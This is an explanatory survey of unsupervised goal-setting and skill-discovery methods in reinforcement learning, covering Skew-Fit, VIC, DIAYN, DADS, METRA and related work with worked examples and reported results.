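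The result covers only how often each state serves as a goal. The two arms might still have different encoders, and so different measures of how close a state is to a goal. Real training also stops long before the limit. And if an arm can knock the puck off the table for good, some states can't be reached from others, so an early accident can permanently restrict what the arm can practise.

Whether goals are uniform also depends on how one measures the states, which Pitis and colleagues raise as a likely problem for learned goal spaces. The agent's history doesn't determine which measure to use. For puck positions in a circle of radius 20 cm, a quarter of the goals lie within 10 cm of the centre if they are uniform over the area, but half do if they are uniform over the distance from the centre.

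### From simulated tasks to a real door

Pong and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk to chosen positions in a simulated labyrinth and compared Skew-Fit with five other methods. Only Skew-Fit made significant progress, while the other goal-choosing methods mostly set goals near the start.

They then tested Skew-Fit on three simulated arm tasks with camera images: opening a door, pushing a puck and picking up an object. It ended closer to the targets than RIG and the other methods they tried, and in the pushing task, reweighting halved the final distance. They ran RIG without its pre-trained image model so that both methods learned from pictures taken during practice, which probably suits Skew-Fit better. Later tests by Nguyen and colleagues gave more mixed results.

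The most direct evidence for the mechanism is how often the arm picked up the object during practice. With Skew-Fit, a few early pickups led to more goals with the object in the air, and the arm lifted it more and more often. The pickup rate hardly rose after the first 100,000 steps with the other methods.

In a real-world test, a Sawyer robot arm practiced with a door mounted on a table, using a camera and receiving no reward for opening the door. After every seven and a half minutes of practice, the team gave the policy five goal pictures and judged by eye whether the door finished at the right angle. RIG only began to open the door after five hours. With Skew-Fit, the arm opened it occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half, and eventually succeeded 95% of the time. Pong and colleagues describe this as the first time a robot had learned to open a door on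 its own without a task-specific reward from a user.

The engineers confined the robot arm's hand to a 10 cm cube next to a door that turned through 45 degrees. Little else in the scene could change, so a rare picture was quite likely to show an open door, even though nobody had singled that out as a goal.

### Are rare states worth practising?

For some purposes, variety is close to the actual aim. In *The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026), an agent sets itself diverse goals in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. By making small local changes, the agent discovered stable, self-maintaining patterns at a higher rate than simpler search methods did. Coverage also remains an objective for general training before any task is known, as in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*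 (2026).

In a scene richer than the door's, however, a rare state can be useless. Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020), in *GRIMGEP*, put a simulated agent in three rooms, one with a television. The agent could switch it on but could not control which of 50,000 photographs appeared, so almost every view of the screen was new and the agent could rarely reproduce one. Skew-Fit chose the lit television for 45% of its goals at one setting of $\alpha$ and 23% at another. The agent also got worse at goals it had learned earlier.

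Kovač and colleagues address this by grouping the goals and favouring groups in which performance is changing. If the score for pictures of an office chair goes from 0.2 to 0.5, that group has a learning progress of 0.3, while a television group stuck at 0.05 has none. Within the chosen group, Skew-Fit selects goals as before. This cut the television's share to between 10% and 15% and raised the test score from about 0.35 to about 0.53. The test goals showed every object except the television, so the experimenters had already decided that the television didn't matter. They also warn that nothing in such a method favours morally or socially acceptable behaviour.

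Other goals are out of reach. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each goal by estimating how reachable it is, from 0 to 1, and dividing that estimate by the number of past visits. A goal with 50 visits and a reachability of 0.5 scores 0.01, while one with two visits and a reachability of 0.001 scores 0.0005, although rarity alone would favour the second. In two grid worlds, including reachability cut the selection of impossible goals to about an eighth. But the method can propose only states the agent has already encountered, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that visit counts fail with camera images because nearly every image is unique.

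Even if every state is reachable, there may be far too many to cover. *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) calls uniform coverage of a large space potentially infeasible or extremely wasteful, and instead aims to cover the kinds of behaviour that appear in demonstrations. Whoever supplies the demonstrations therefore helps decide what is worth exploring.

Some evidence on how this compares with human exploration comes from *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), in which adults and children played a Minecraft-like game for up to 20 minutes without being told its objectives. Players who visited a greater variety of states also achieved more. This variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while *empowerment*, or how much a player's actions can influence what happens next, kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety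 is a better guide early in exploration and empowerment is a better one later. These findings are correlations, and the researchers had simplified the states by hand so that trivial differences, such as the exact positions of trees, would not count as variety.

Some recent work on self-imposed goals does not use rarity to choose them. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trains one policy to find difficult goals in grid worlds and another to achieve them. The second practises goals that it is expected to achieve between 10% and 90% of the time after several episodes of adaptation. Within 20 episodes in new environments, it reached more than twice as many goals as an agent trained with DIAYN. But in two of the three benchmarks, it earned no reward on 60% of the test tasks.

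The agent in that work chooses among goals by difficulty, but Pappalardo wrote the rule that turns a state into a goal. One version of the rule records how many of each object the grid contains, and another records the agent's position and the exact layout. Pappalardo calls the choice of rule an inductive bias, or built-in preference, about which behaviours are worth mastering. On a door-unlocking test, the agent trained with object counts scored 0.75 on average and the one trained with exact layouts scored 0.02. In a large empty room, the agent trained with exact layouts did better, 0.47 to 0.17, though results varied widely between runs.

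## How does an agent acquire skills with no goal image and no task reward?

In RIG and Skew-Fit, a goal represents a scene that the camera could record, so the agent has a target before it starts moving. Other methods start without a target. They give the policy an arbitrary code, such as the number 3, and reward it when a second network can identify the code from the agent's behavior. The code has no meaning at first, but by the end of training the number 3 may correspond to running backwards.

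### Counting what an agent can do

In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC), Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) set out to find everything an agent can reliably bring about from a given state. VIC trains *options*, which are policies that run for a while and then stop. Two options count as different only if they tend to end in different states. If one option always leads to state A and two others always lead to state B, the three count as only two distinct options.

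VIC maximises $I(\Omega; s_f \mid s_0)$, the mutual information between the option $\Omega$ and the final state $s_f$, given the starting state $s_0$. If the agent picks the three options in the example equally often, the mutual information is 0.92 bits. It rises to 1 bit if the agent picks the first option half the time, and to 1.58 bits if the agent picks all three equally often and learns to reach a new state C with the third.

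Computing this exactly would require the true probability of each option given the final state. VIC trains a network $q$ to estimate that probability and gives the policy the reward $\log q(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f) - \log p(\Omega \mid s_0)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking that option at the start. VIC can also adjust $p$ so that it picks options with high rewards more often.

In one test, Gregor and colleagues trained 30 options in a grid world that pushed the agent in a random direction after one in five steps. The options still learned to end in different, compact parts of the grid.

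A second version of VIC, which treats the agent's actions as the option, shows how this measure differs from rarity. The agent saw pairs of handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit, but the environment chose at random which handwritten example of each digit to display. Billions of pictures were possible, but they showed only 100 different pairs of digits. The agent's measured control corresponded to 99.5 distinguishable outcomes, so it had learned to treat different handwritten 4s as the same outcome without being told which digit was which. VIC's measure gives no reward for pictures the agent can't control, like those on the television in Kovač and colleagues' experiment, because they carry no information about what the agent did.

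The version with explicit options was hard to train. It failed when Gregor and colleagues replaced its linear functions with neural networks. It worked again only when they held the reward fixed while the policy learned, and the policy fixed while the reward changed. It also explored badly. When the agent finds a new state, $q$ has not yet learned which option leads there, so the reward is low. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of such methods, concludes that this penalty discourages exploration.

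### The three terms of DIAYN

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, applied the approach to simulated legged robots. In their method, DIAYN, a *skill* is the policy's behaviour while its code $z$ is fixed, and the *discriminator* is the network that guesses $z$. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) fits VIC and DIAYN into one template, in which the program draws a code, runs the policy and trains a network to recover the code. Within this template, the two methods differ mainly in the network's input. VIC's network uses only the final state, while DIAYN's uses every state, so its policy gets a reward at every step.

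DIAYN's training objective has three terms:

$$\mathcal{F} = I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S)$$

The first term is the mutual information between states and skills, so the states an agent visits should reveal its skill. The second is the entropy of the actions in each state, taken over all skills together. The third penalizes actions that reveal the skill when the state does not. For example, a robot arm could signal which skill it is using by how hard it squeezes a cup, without moving the cup. Eysenbach and colleagues did not want this to count as a skill because an onlooker would see no difference.

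Writing out the definitions and cancelling leaves

$$\mathcal{F} = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z)$$

In this form, the program should use many skills, the skill should be easy to infer from the state, and each skill should act as randomly as it can. The last requirement pushes skills apart. A skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will often stray into them, and the discriminator will confuse the two, so it does better to move somewhere with more room.

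Eysenbach and colleagues worked out the exact optimal solution for a small grid. With two skills, each skill moves evenly over its own half of the grid. On a square grid, splitting top from bottom scores the same as splitting left from right, so the objective doesn't determine which split the agent learns. On an oblong grid, the split with the shorter border scores higher on the randomness term.

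### From the objective to a reward

The difficult part is again $H(Z \mid S)$, which depends on the true probability $p(z \mid s)$ that skill $z$ produced a visit to state $s$. DIAYN substitutes the discriminator's estimate $q(z \mid s)$, which gives a lower bound:

$$\mathcal{F} \geq H(A \mid S, Z) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right]$$

The bound holds because no estimate can have a higher average log-probability than the true probabilities. Suppose skill 1 accounts for 80% of the visits to some state and skill 2 for the other 20%. A discriminator that outputs these figures has an average log-probability of about −0.50, using natural logarithms. One that outputs 50% for each averages −0.69. Training the discriminator therefore brings the bound closer to the true value, and training the policy raises the bound.

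The expression in square brackets becomes the reward for each step:

$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

With four equally likely skills, $p(z)$ is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.25) \approx 1.28$. A probability of 0.25 is no better than chance, so the reward is 0. At 0.05, the discriminator puts most of the probability on the wrong skills, and the reward is about −1.61. The highest possible reward is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, when the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 1.

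Although $p(z)$ is constant here, leaving it out would make every reward negative, even for a skill that the discriminator recognises easily. At a confidence of 0.9, a full episode of 1,000 steps would earn a total reward of about −105, while falling over after ten steps would earn about −1, so a hopping robot would learn to fall over at once. With $p(z)$ included, the long episode earns about 1,281 and the short one about 13. Eysenbach and colleagues add that the term can be left out in tasks such as mountain car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill and finishing quickly is desirable. The choice to include the constant therefore reflects a designer's view of what the robot should be doing.

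### The training loop

1. The program draws a skill at random and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. The policy receives the current state and the code $z$, and chooses actions.
3. The discriminator estimates from each state which skill is running, and the program computes the reward from its estimate.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher rewards while keeping its actions varied. Eysenbach and colleagues give this variety a weight of 0.1.
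5. The program trains the discriminator on the states visited, with the actual skill as the correct answer.

At first all four skills behave much alike, so the discriminator assigns each a probability of about 0.25 and the rewards are close to zero. If skill 3 happens to drift left slightly more often than the others, the discriminator learns to give it a probability of, say, 0.3 in states on the left, for a reward of about 0.18. The policy then goes left more often under code 3, which makes the skill easier to identify and increases the reward. The two networks improve together instead of competing, and Eysenbach and colleagues credit this for the method's relative stability.

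### Why DIAYN fixes how often each skill comes up

VIC can learn the distribution $p(z)$ from which it draws its options, while in DIAYN the designers fix it as uniform. There is a reasonable argument for learning it, since in the example with states A and B, choosing the first option half the time gave more mutual information than choosing all three equally often. But this assumes that the options are fully trained. During training, the agent might still learn to reach C with the third option, but it needs to practice that option to do so.

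Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with 50 skills, in a version of DIAYN that repeatedly set each skill's probability in proportion to $e^{\ell(z)}$, where $\ell(z)$ is the average log-probability that the discriminator assigns to skill $z$ while $z$ is running. Suppose there are four skills, and the discriminator consistently identifies two with a confidence of 0.9 and the other two with 0.3. The first two would each get 37.5% of the practice and the others 12.5% each. The skills with less practice then improve more slowly, and the discriminator assigns them lower probability because they come up less often, so their share falls again. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, after the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the way recognition goes to those who already have it. A similar loop keeps RIG practising with closed doors.

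The *effective number* of skills, $e^{H(Z)}$, is 50 if all skills are equally likely and 1 if the program always picks the same one. With a learned distribution, it fell about tenfold, to roughly five.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because a uniform distribution over 50 skills has an effective number of 50 even if all the skills do the same thing. Better evidence comes from a test in which the agent had to pick the skill that best matched a recorded movement. Over 600 tasks, the agent came closer to the recordings with a fixed distribution than with a learned one. The test used a modified DIAYN to stand in for VIC, and Gregor and colleagues had themselves fixed the distribution in their grid world. Later work on VIC has sometimes also fixed the distribution, as in *IR-VIC* (2019), which cites DIAYN for the choice.

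When the agent could choose which skills to practise, it concentrated on a few that were already easy to recognise. It learned a wider range when the designers had it sample skills from a uniform distribution, which doesn't specify what any of the skills should do. Letting the learning process make more decisions therefore need not give an agent more goals of its own. The designers still set the number of codes, which limits how many skills the agent can learn, as *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) points out.

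### What the robots learned

Eysenbach and colleagues trained three standard simulated robots without rewarding them for moving forward, which is what the usual benchmarks measure. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line.

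They then scored each skill with the benchmark rewards, which had not been used in training. Some skills kept the hopper upright for the whole episode and scored at least 1,000, while others made it fall over immediately and scored under 100. Algorithms trained directly on the hopper benchmark score between 1,000 and 3,000. On the half-cheetah, running forwards scored well, and flipping or running on the spot scored about −100. The ant did worst. None of its learned skills scored more than the roughly 1,000 that an untrained ant gets for doing nothing, because the benchmark rewards survival.

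Eysenbach and colleagues describe DIAYN as solving some benchmarks without ever receiving their rewards. This is true of the training, but someone still had to use the benchmark reward to find the right skill among dozens. DIAYN gives running forwards no more reward than running backwards or repeatedly landing nose-first, as long as the discriminator can tell them apart.

Eysenbach and colleagues took the best learned skill for each benchmark and trained it further on the task reward. Averaged over five runs, all three robots learned faster this way than from scratch. The researchers didn't count the time spent acquiring the skills, because they assumed that only task rewards are hard to obtain.

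They also trained a second policy, a *meta-controller*, to choose which skill to run next. The half-cheetah had to cross hurdles 25 cm high and three metres apart, and its meta-controller chose a skill every ten steps. The ant had to visit five waypoints in order around a square with four-metre sides, earning one point for each, and its meta-controller chose a skill every 100 steps. On both tasks the meta-controller did better than three established methods that did not use skills. The ant improved further when the discriminator received only the position of the ant's centre of mass. Designers can use this restriction to steer the skills towards locomotion.

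To imitate a recorded sequence of states, the program used the discriminator to pick the skill most likely to have produced it. With this method, the half-cheetah copied standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but failed to copy a handstand. In the 600-task test, 50 skills gave closer matches than five. The recordings in that test came from other runs of DIAYN, so they probably showed the kinds of movement that DIAYN tends to find.

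Belikov (2026) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that the objective doesn't specify how to combine skills or guarantee that they can reach any given goal. Trivial behaviour can also satisfy it. An agent that starts at the centre of a disc could assign each skill a thin slice and stay near the centre, because its direction alone identifies the skill. With four skills, the reward can't exceed 1.39 per step however far the agent travels, which is why the later method METRA rewards distance.

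### Making skills predictable

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, changed what the skill has to be informative about. DIAYN asks whether the current state reveals the skill. Their method, DADS, asks how much the skill reveals about the next state $s'$, given the current one:

$$I(s'; z \mid s) = H(s' \mid s) - H(s' \mid s, z)$$

Different skills should lead to different next states, and each skill's next state should be easy to predict. Instead of a discriminator, the program trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and the skill. To compute the reward, the program divides the actual next state's likelihood under the current skill by its average likelihood under randomly drawn skills, then takes the natural logarithm. If these likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$.

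With DADS, the half-cheetah still learned to run in both directions, but the method discouraged flips because the landing is hard to predict. The ant rarely flipped over, and its paths varied much less between runs of the same skill than with DIAYN. This consistency mattered when Sharma and colleagues trained a meta-controller to steer the ant to goals up to 15 metres away along each axis. The meta-controller succeeded with DADS skills and failed with DIAYN skills, even though they had restricted both sets of skills to the ant's position on the ground. Eysenbach and colleagues had reported success with DIAYN on their own, smaller course.

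The agent can also use the prediction network to plan. It simulates several sequences of skills, carries out the first part of the best one and then plans again, with no further training for the task. This worked better than a standard planning method trained on the test goal itself.

### Is a skill a goal?

Colas and colleagues define a goal as an embedding paired with a reward function, and a DIAYN skill has both. The embedding is the code $z$, and the reward function is $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, which differs from skill to skill and depends on the trained discriminator. RIG's designers chose its distance formula, whereas the network that does the scoring in DIAYN is learned. Colas and colleagues call such methods complete autotelic algorithms because these algorithms set their own goals and learn the corresponding reward functions.

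They also observe that papers on these methods seldom mention goals at all. Gregor and colleagues are something of an exception, since they present VIC as a way of learning the goals that earlier methods had taken as given. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later argued that ordinary goal-conditioned learning falls under the same objective as VIC and DIAYN, and it describes skills as "latent goals". It is easy to see how by writing the discriminator by hand. Let $q(z \mid s)$ be a bell curve over goals, centred on the current state, with a fixed width $\sigma$. Then

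$$\log q(z \mid s) = -\frac{\lVert s - z \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The reward is now the negative squared distance to the goal, up to scale. An engineer would write a similar reward for reaching a position. On this view, reaching a hand-written goal differs from performing a learned skill mainly in how much of $q$ the designer has fixed.

Even with a shared formula, the code may not be a goal in the ordinary sense. Colas and colleagues start from the psychologists Elliot and Fryer's definition of a goal as a cognitive representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. At the start of DIAYN's training, code 3 doesn't represent any future state, and swapping codes 3 and 7 throughout would change only the numbering.

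The test of success also changes with the behaviour during training. Suppose skill 3 begins as a slow run and gradually turns into a flip. A RIG agent that did this with a picture of the slow run as its goal would be failing. In DIAYN, the discriminator trains on the flips, learns to associate them with code 3, and soon gives high rewards for flipping. The skill fails only if it becomes hard to tell from the others. At this stage the code looks more like a label for whatever the policy does than a goal.

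The case for calling a skill code a goal is stronger once training stops. With the discriminator frozen, code 3 picks out a definite set of states, which fits Rolf and Asada's definition of a goal as a set of equivalent states, and the policy can fail to reach them. The discriminator can also classify movements that the policy did not produce, as in the imitation tests. If something pushes the agent off course, a policy that has learned the skill well should correct for it, as the options did in VIC's noisy grid, whereas a replayed recording of movements would not. By this standard, the ant's DIAYN skills are weaker candidates than its DADS skills, because the same DIAYN code could take the ant to quite different places.

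A code seems to become a goal gradually, as a stable test and a policy that steers towards passing it develop together. The agent was already flipping, more or less by accident, when flipping became what code 3 required. This complicates the question of authorship, because the designers did not ask for a flip and the agent did not choose flipping as an aim and then learn how to do it.

### Skills in a language model

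*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. Training such a model to be right on its first attempt tends to make its attempts alike, so extra attempts help little. UpSkill draws a number uniformly from 1 to 5 and puts it before the problem in a short prefix, such as "Strategy 3", that doesn't describe the strategy.

The reward compares the probability of each token, a word or piece of a word, under the current prefix with its average probability under all five. If a token has a probability of 0.6 under strategy 3 and 0.1 under each of the others, the average is 0.2 and the token contributes $\ln(0.6/0.2) = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The model can compute these probabilities itself, so no separate discriminator is necessary. In the main experiments, Shah and colleagues add this reward to one for correct answers.

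In the first experiment, a small model learned to pick one of three digits as a target and combine the other two to reach it. Without the additional reward, the model was right 79.3% of the time, and five attempts were no better than one. With it, at least one of five attempts was right 89.7% of the time, but a single attempt succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The model had come to favour different arithmetic operations for different numbers, some riskier than others.

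On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they trained three open models on 2,000 problems and tested them on 500 others. These are the changes, relative to the original model, in how often at least one of five attempts was right:

| Model | Reward for correct answers | With the mutual information reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | +3.8% | +7.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +2.8% | +3.6% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +5.2% | −9.8% |

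The first two models gained without getting worse on single attempts. Shah and colleagues suspect that the third was too small and already too heavily trained to tolerate the change. The benefit also did not carry over to a programming test.

In these runs the correctness reward supplies the aim and the code selects how to pursue it, so "strategy" is a fair name for what the model learns. Shah and colleagues also tried the mutual information reward alone, a setup closer to DIAYN. The share of problems solved within five attempts still rose, by 5.2% for Qwen and 0.8% for Llama, even though that reward did not depend on whether an answer was right.

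## How far does the choice of training objective decide which skills appear?

Because DIAYN rewards skills only for being distinguishable, a four-legged robot could earn almost the maximum reward by standing still and leaning at a slightly different angle for each skill.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that agents trained to maximise the mutual information between states and skills often learn simple, static behaviours because mutual information ignores distance. If every movement became a hundred times larger, the mutual information would stay the same.

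*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) gives a grid example in which two sets of four skills have the same mutual information between skills and states, although one set covers twice as many squares. In the first set, each skill stays on a single square of its own. The state entropy is 2 bits, and knowing the skill removes all of it, so the mutual information is 2 bits. In the second set, each skill covers two squares of its own. The state entropy is 3 bits, and knowing the skill leaves 1 bit, so the mutual information is again 2 bits.

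Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, trained agents in a maze for 250,000 steps. DIAYN and DADS learned paths that were easy to tell apart, but neither reached the right-hand side of the maze.

### Replacing information with distance

METRA (Metric-Aware Abstraction) replaces mutual information with the *Wasserstein dependency measure*. This measure compares a record of many attempts, each listing a skill and the state it led to, with a copy in which the skills are shuffled so that they no longer match the states. It is the least amount of movement needed to turn the real record into the shuffled one.

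Suppose one skill pushes a puck to the left and another pushes it to the right, equally often. In the shuffled record, each skill is paired with each side half the time. To match that record by moving only the pucks, half of them have to cross the gap between the two sides. The average movement is 1 cm if the gap is 2 cm, and 20 cm if the gap is 40 cm. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

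How far the training objective decides which skills appear depends on how the designer measures distance. Straight-line distance makes sense for coordinates but not for camera images. Park and colleagues chose temporal distance, counted in steps, which is the same whether the agent receives coordinates or pixels.

Finding the cheapest rearrangement directly is impractical. METRA instead trains a network $\phi$, which gives each state a code, together with the policy. Over an episode of $T$ steps, they maximise

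$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)\cdot z\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s') \rVert \le 1$$

for all adjacent states $s$ and $s'$, meaning states one step apart. In the continuous version, the skill $z$ is a random direction in the latent space, written as an arrow of length 1. The reward for each step is

$$r = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)\cdot z$$

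which is how far the code moves in that direction. For example, let $z$ be (0.6, 0.8). A step that changes the code from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8) follows the arrow exactly and earns 1. A step of the same length at right angles to the arrow earns 0, and a step backwards earns −1.

The constraint keeps the codes of consecutive states at most 1 apart, so states that are $k$ steps apart have codes at most $k$ apart. Without it, the network could increase the reward by multiplying every code by a thousand.

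### Why travelling pays more than posing

When the rewards for two successive steps are added, the middle state cancels: $\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_0)$ plus $\phi(s_2) - \phi(s_1)$ is $\phi(s_2) - \phi(s_0)$. The same happens all the way along an episode, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = \big(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)\big)\cdot z$$

Only the first and last states count. If a robot can reach a pose in 5 steps, the pose earns at most 5 over the whole episode, because the code stops changing once the robot holds still. Episodes for the four-legged ant last 200 steps, so travelling away from the start the whole time can earn up to 200. DIAYN with four skills could pay 1.39 for each of the 195 steps spent holding the pose, or about 270 in all. (METRA's training also discounts later rewards by 0.99 per step. This lowers its two totals to about 4.9 and 87, but travelling still earns far more.)

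Park and colleagues write that the choice of metric "determines the *priority* by which the behaviors are learned". Some behaviors take priority because the latent space is small. A legged robot can move its joints through their full range in a few time steps, but crossing the floor may take hundreds. If the latent space has only two dimensions, the reward is highest when they encode the robot's position on the floor. This happened with the ant and with a humanoid that received only images. DIAYN and DADS had sometimes used a similar focus chosen by hand.

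Park and colleagues prove a link between a simplified version of METRA and principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most. If the reachable states form an ellipsoid 100 steps long, 60 wide and 4 thick, a two-number code records a state's position along the length and width but not the thickness.

The metric also disfavors results that are slow to make and quick to undo. If an arm needs 100 steps to build a tower of blocks but can knock it down in one, the standing and fallen towers are adjacent states, so their codes can be at most 1 apart. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses the shorter of the temporal distances in each direction between two states, but they consider this less of a problem in their tests, where the robots can mostly undo a movement as easily as they make it.

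### What METRA's robots learned

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. The ant and the half-cheetah received their states as numbers, while a quadruped, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received only 64-by-64-pixel images. They measured coverage for the walking robots by running 48 randomly drawn skills and counting the unit squares of floor the robot entered, or unit lengths for the half-cheetah. They repeated the main comparisons with eight random seeds.

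METRA had the best coverage in most environments, and it was the only method that learned to move the image-based quadruped and humanoid around. An earlier method, LSD, which maximises straight-line distance, taught the ant and half-cheetah to travel but failed with images. Methods that seek new states mostly produced chaotic movement. The ant's state has 29 dimensions, so it could keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere.

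Floor coverage is a favourable test for METRA because it is close to what METRA's objective rewards. A half-cheetah that learned ten kinds of flip on the spot would score almost nothing on coverage. The designers also coloured the floor so that the image-based robots could infer their position. But METRA also did well on tests that matched its objective less closely. When a meta-controller learned to choose among the skills, METRA's were the best or nearly the best on all five tasks, including jumping hurdles.

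Each METRA skill is a direction of travel, so the agent can also pursue a goal picture without further training by using the direction from its current code to the goal's code. If the current code is (2, 1) and the goal's code is (5, 5), the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8), and the policy runs the skill with that direction.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) later reported results for the two robots that see only images in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*. When the robots started from the usual position, a controller using METRA's skills reached random goals on the floor 60% of the time with the quadruped and 35% with the humanoid.

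### Is it still mutual information?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA is itself a kind of mutual information skill learning (MISL) method, with one important change to the policy's reward. They therefore disagree with the conclusion that METRA's success seemed to support, that mutual information was the wrong thing to maximise.

In theory, METRA's constraint applies to every pair of adjacent states, but the code enforces it only on average. After 20 million steps of training on the ant, the average squared length of a latent step was 0.9884, and individual steps varied around that. The limits of 5 and 200 in the earlier example therefore describe the constraint as written. In the trained system, a pose could earn somewhat more than 5 if the latent steps leading to it were long.

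With this looser constraint, training $\phi$ is close to *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns to match things that belong together and separate things that do not. Here it matches each change of code with the skill that produced it, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\phi \cdot z\big] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\, e^{\Delta\phi \cdot z'}\right]$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ and $z'$ is a randomly drawn skill. This is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. Zheng and colleagues show that METRA's constraint approximates the second term. When they trained METRA's network with the contrastive formula instead, the ant covered just as much ground.

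METRA, however, rewards the policy with the first term only. For example, the latent space might have one dimension, with +1 and −1 as the only skills. If skill +1 moves the code by 1, the first term is 1 and the full formula gives about 0.57. If it moves the code by 2, the first term doubles to 2, but the full formula rises only to about 0.67. The full formula can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69, however far the code moves. Including the second term would therefore bring back the kind of ceiling that let DIAYN's robot stand still.

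Zheng and colleagues call it an anti-exploration term, and describe METRA's policy as maximising mutual information plus an exploration bonus. When they put the term back into the policy's reward in their own method, the ant failed to discover skills. This supports part of the original criticism. Mutual information works for learning the codes, but a policy rewarded only for mutual information still gets too little reward for travelling.

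*Contrastive successor features* (CSF) learns $\phi$ with the contrastive formula and keeps METRA's reward. It also trains a network to predict a list of numbers representing the total future change in the code under each skill. Multiplying this prediction by $z$ gives the expected reward in the direction of $z$.

Zheng and colleagues tested CSF on METRA's five environments and one more robot arm task, Robobin, with ten random seeds. Overall, it performed roughly as well as METRA. Its coverage matched the best earlier method's on four of the six tasks, but was much better than METRA's on Robobin and worse on the quadruped. It was better on the ant at reaching goals without further training, but somewhat worse on the quadruped, the humanoid and the kitchen. Park, Oh and colleagues found similar results in their 2026 tests of the robots that see only images. With CSF's skills, the humanoid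 succeeded 36% of the time, about the same as with METRA's, but the quadruped only 40%.

Researchers can estimate the same mutual information with many scoring functions, and the choice of function made a large difference. CSF scores a transition by the product $\Delta\phi \cdot z$. When Zheng and colleagues tried three other functions, including one based on squared distance, the ant's coverage collapsed. The goal of maximising mutual information therefore doesn't determine what an agent will learn, because the designers still have to decide how to estimate it.

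### The same robot with a different formula

The reason METRA works is disputed, but changing the training objective changed what the same simulated ant learned in the same empty space. Restoring one term to the policy's reward stopped the ant from discovering skills.

Designers can also change which skills appear by choosing a different distance metric. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) presents several methods as one formula with a different distance in each. According to *COLLIE* (2026), straight-line distance encourages skills that travel far through space, temporal distance encourages skills that end many steps away, and a distance based on transition probability encourages visits to rare states. CSD uses this last kind of distance.

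Le Tolguenec and colleagues compared these methods with DIAYN and their own method, LEADS, which pushes each skill towards states that other skills and earlier policies have seldom visited. Each method learned six skills in each environment. Some of the results are below, as percentages of the largest coverage that any run achieved there:

| Method | Hard maze | Arm moving its gripper | Arm sliding a puck | Finger turning an object |
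|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 43.8 | 68.2 | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| LSD | 70.0 | 54.5 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| CSD | 64.0 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 93.0 |
| METRA | 54.8 | 68.7 | 50.7 | 80.0 |
| LEADS | 90.8 | 88.6 | 91.3 | 81.6 |

METRA's advantage with walking robots did not carry over to all of these tasks. It did no better than DIAYN at moving the gripper or sliding the puck, and it did worse in the maze than LSD, which uses ordinary straight-line distance. These results suggest that no single distance is best for every body and task, but the methods differ in more than their objectives, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the objective as well as the experiment with the ant does.

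Coverage also reveals little about how a robot moves. In *Periodic Skill Discovery*, Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) observe that METRA is strongly biased toward fast movement, since a faster robot ends up further away. Their method, PSD, also uses temporal distance but arranges the codes in circles. The skill is a number $L$, and states $L$ steps apart should lie on opposite sides of a circle of diameter $L$. The robot should therefore return to the same state every $2L$ steps.

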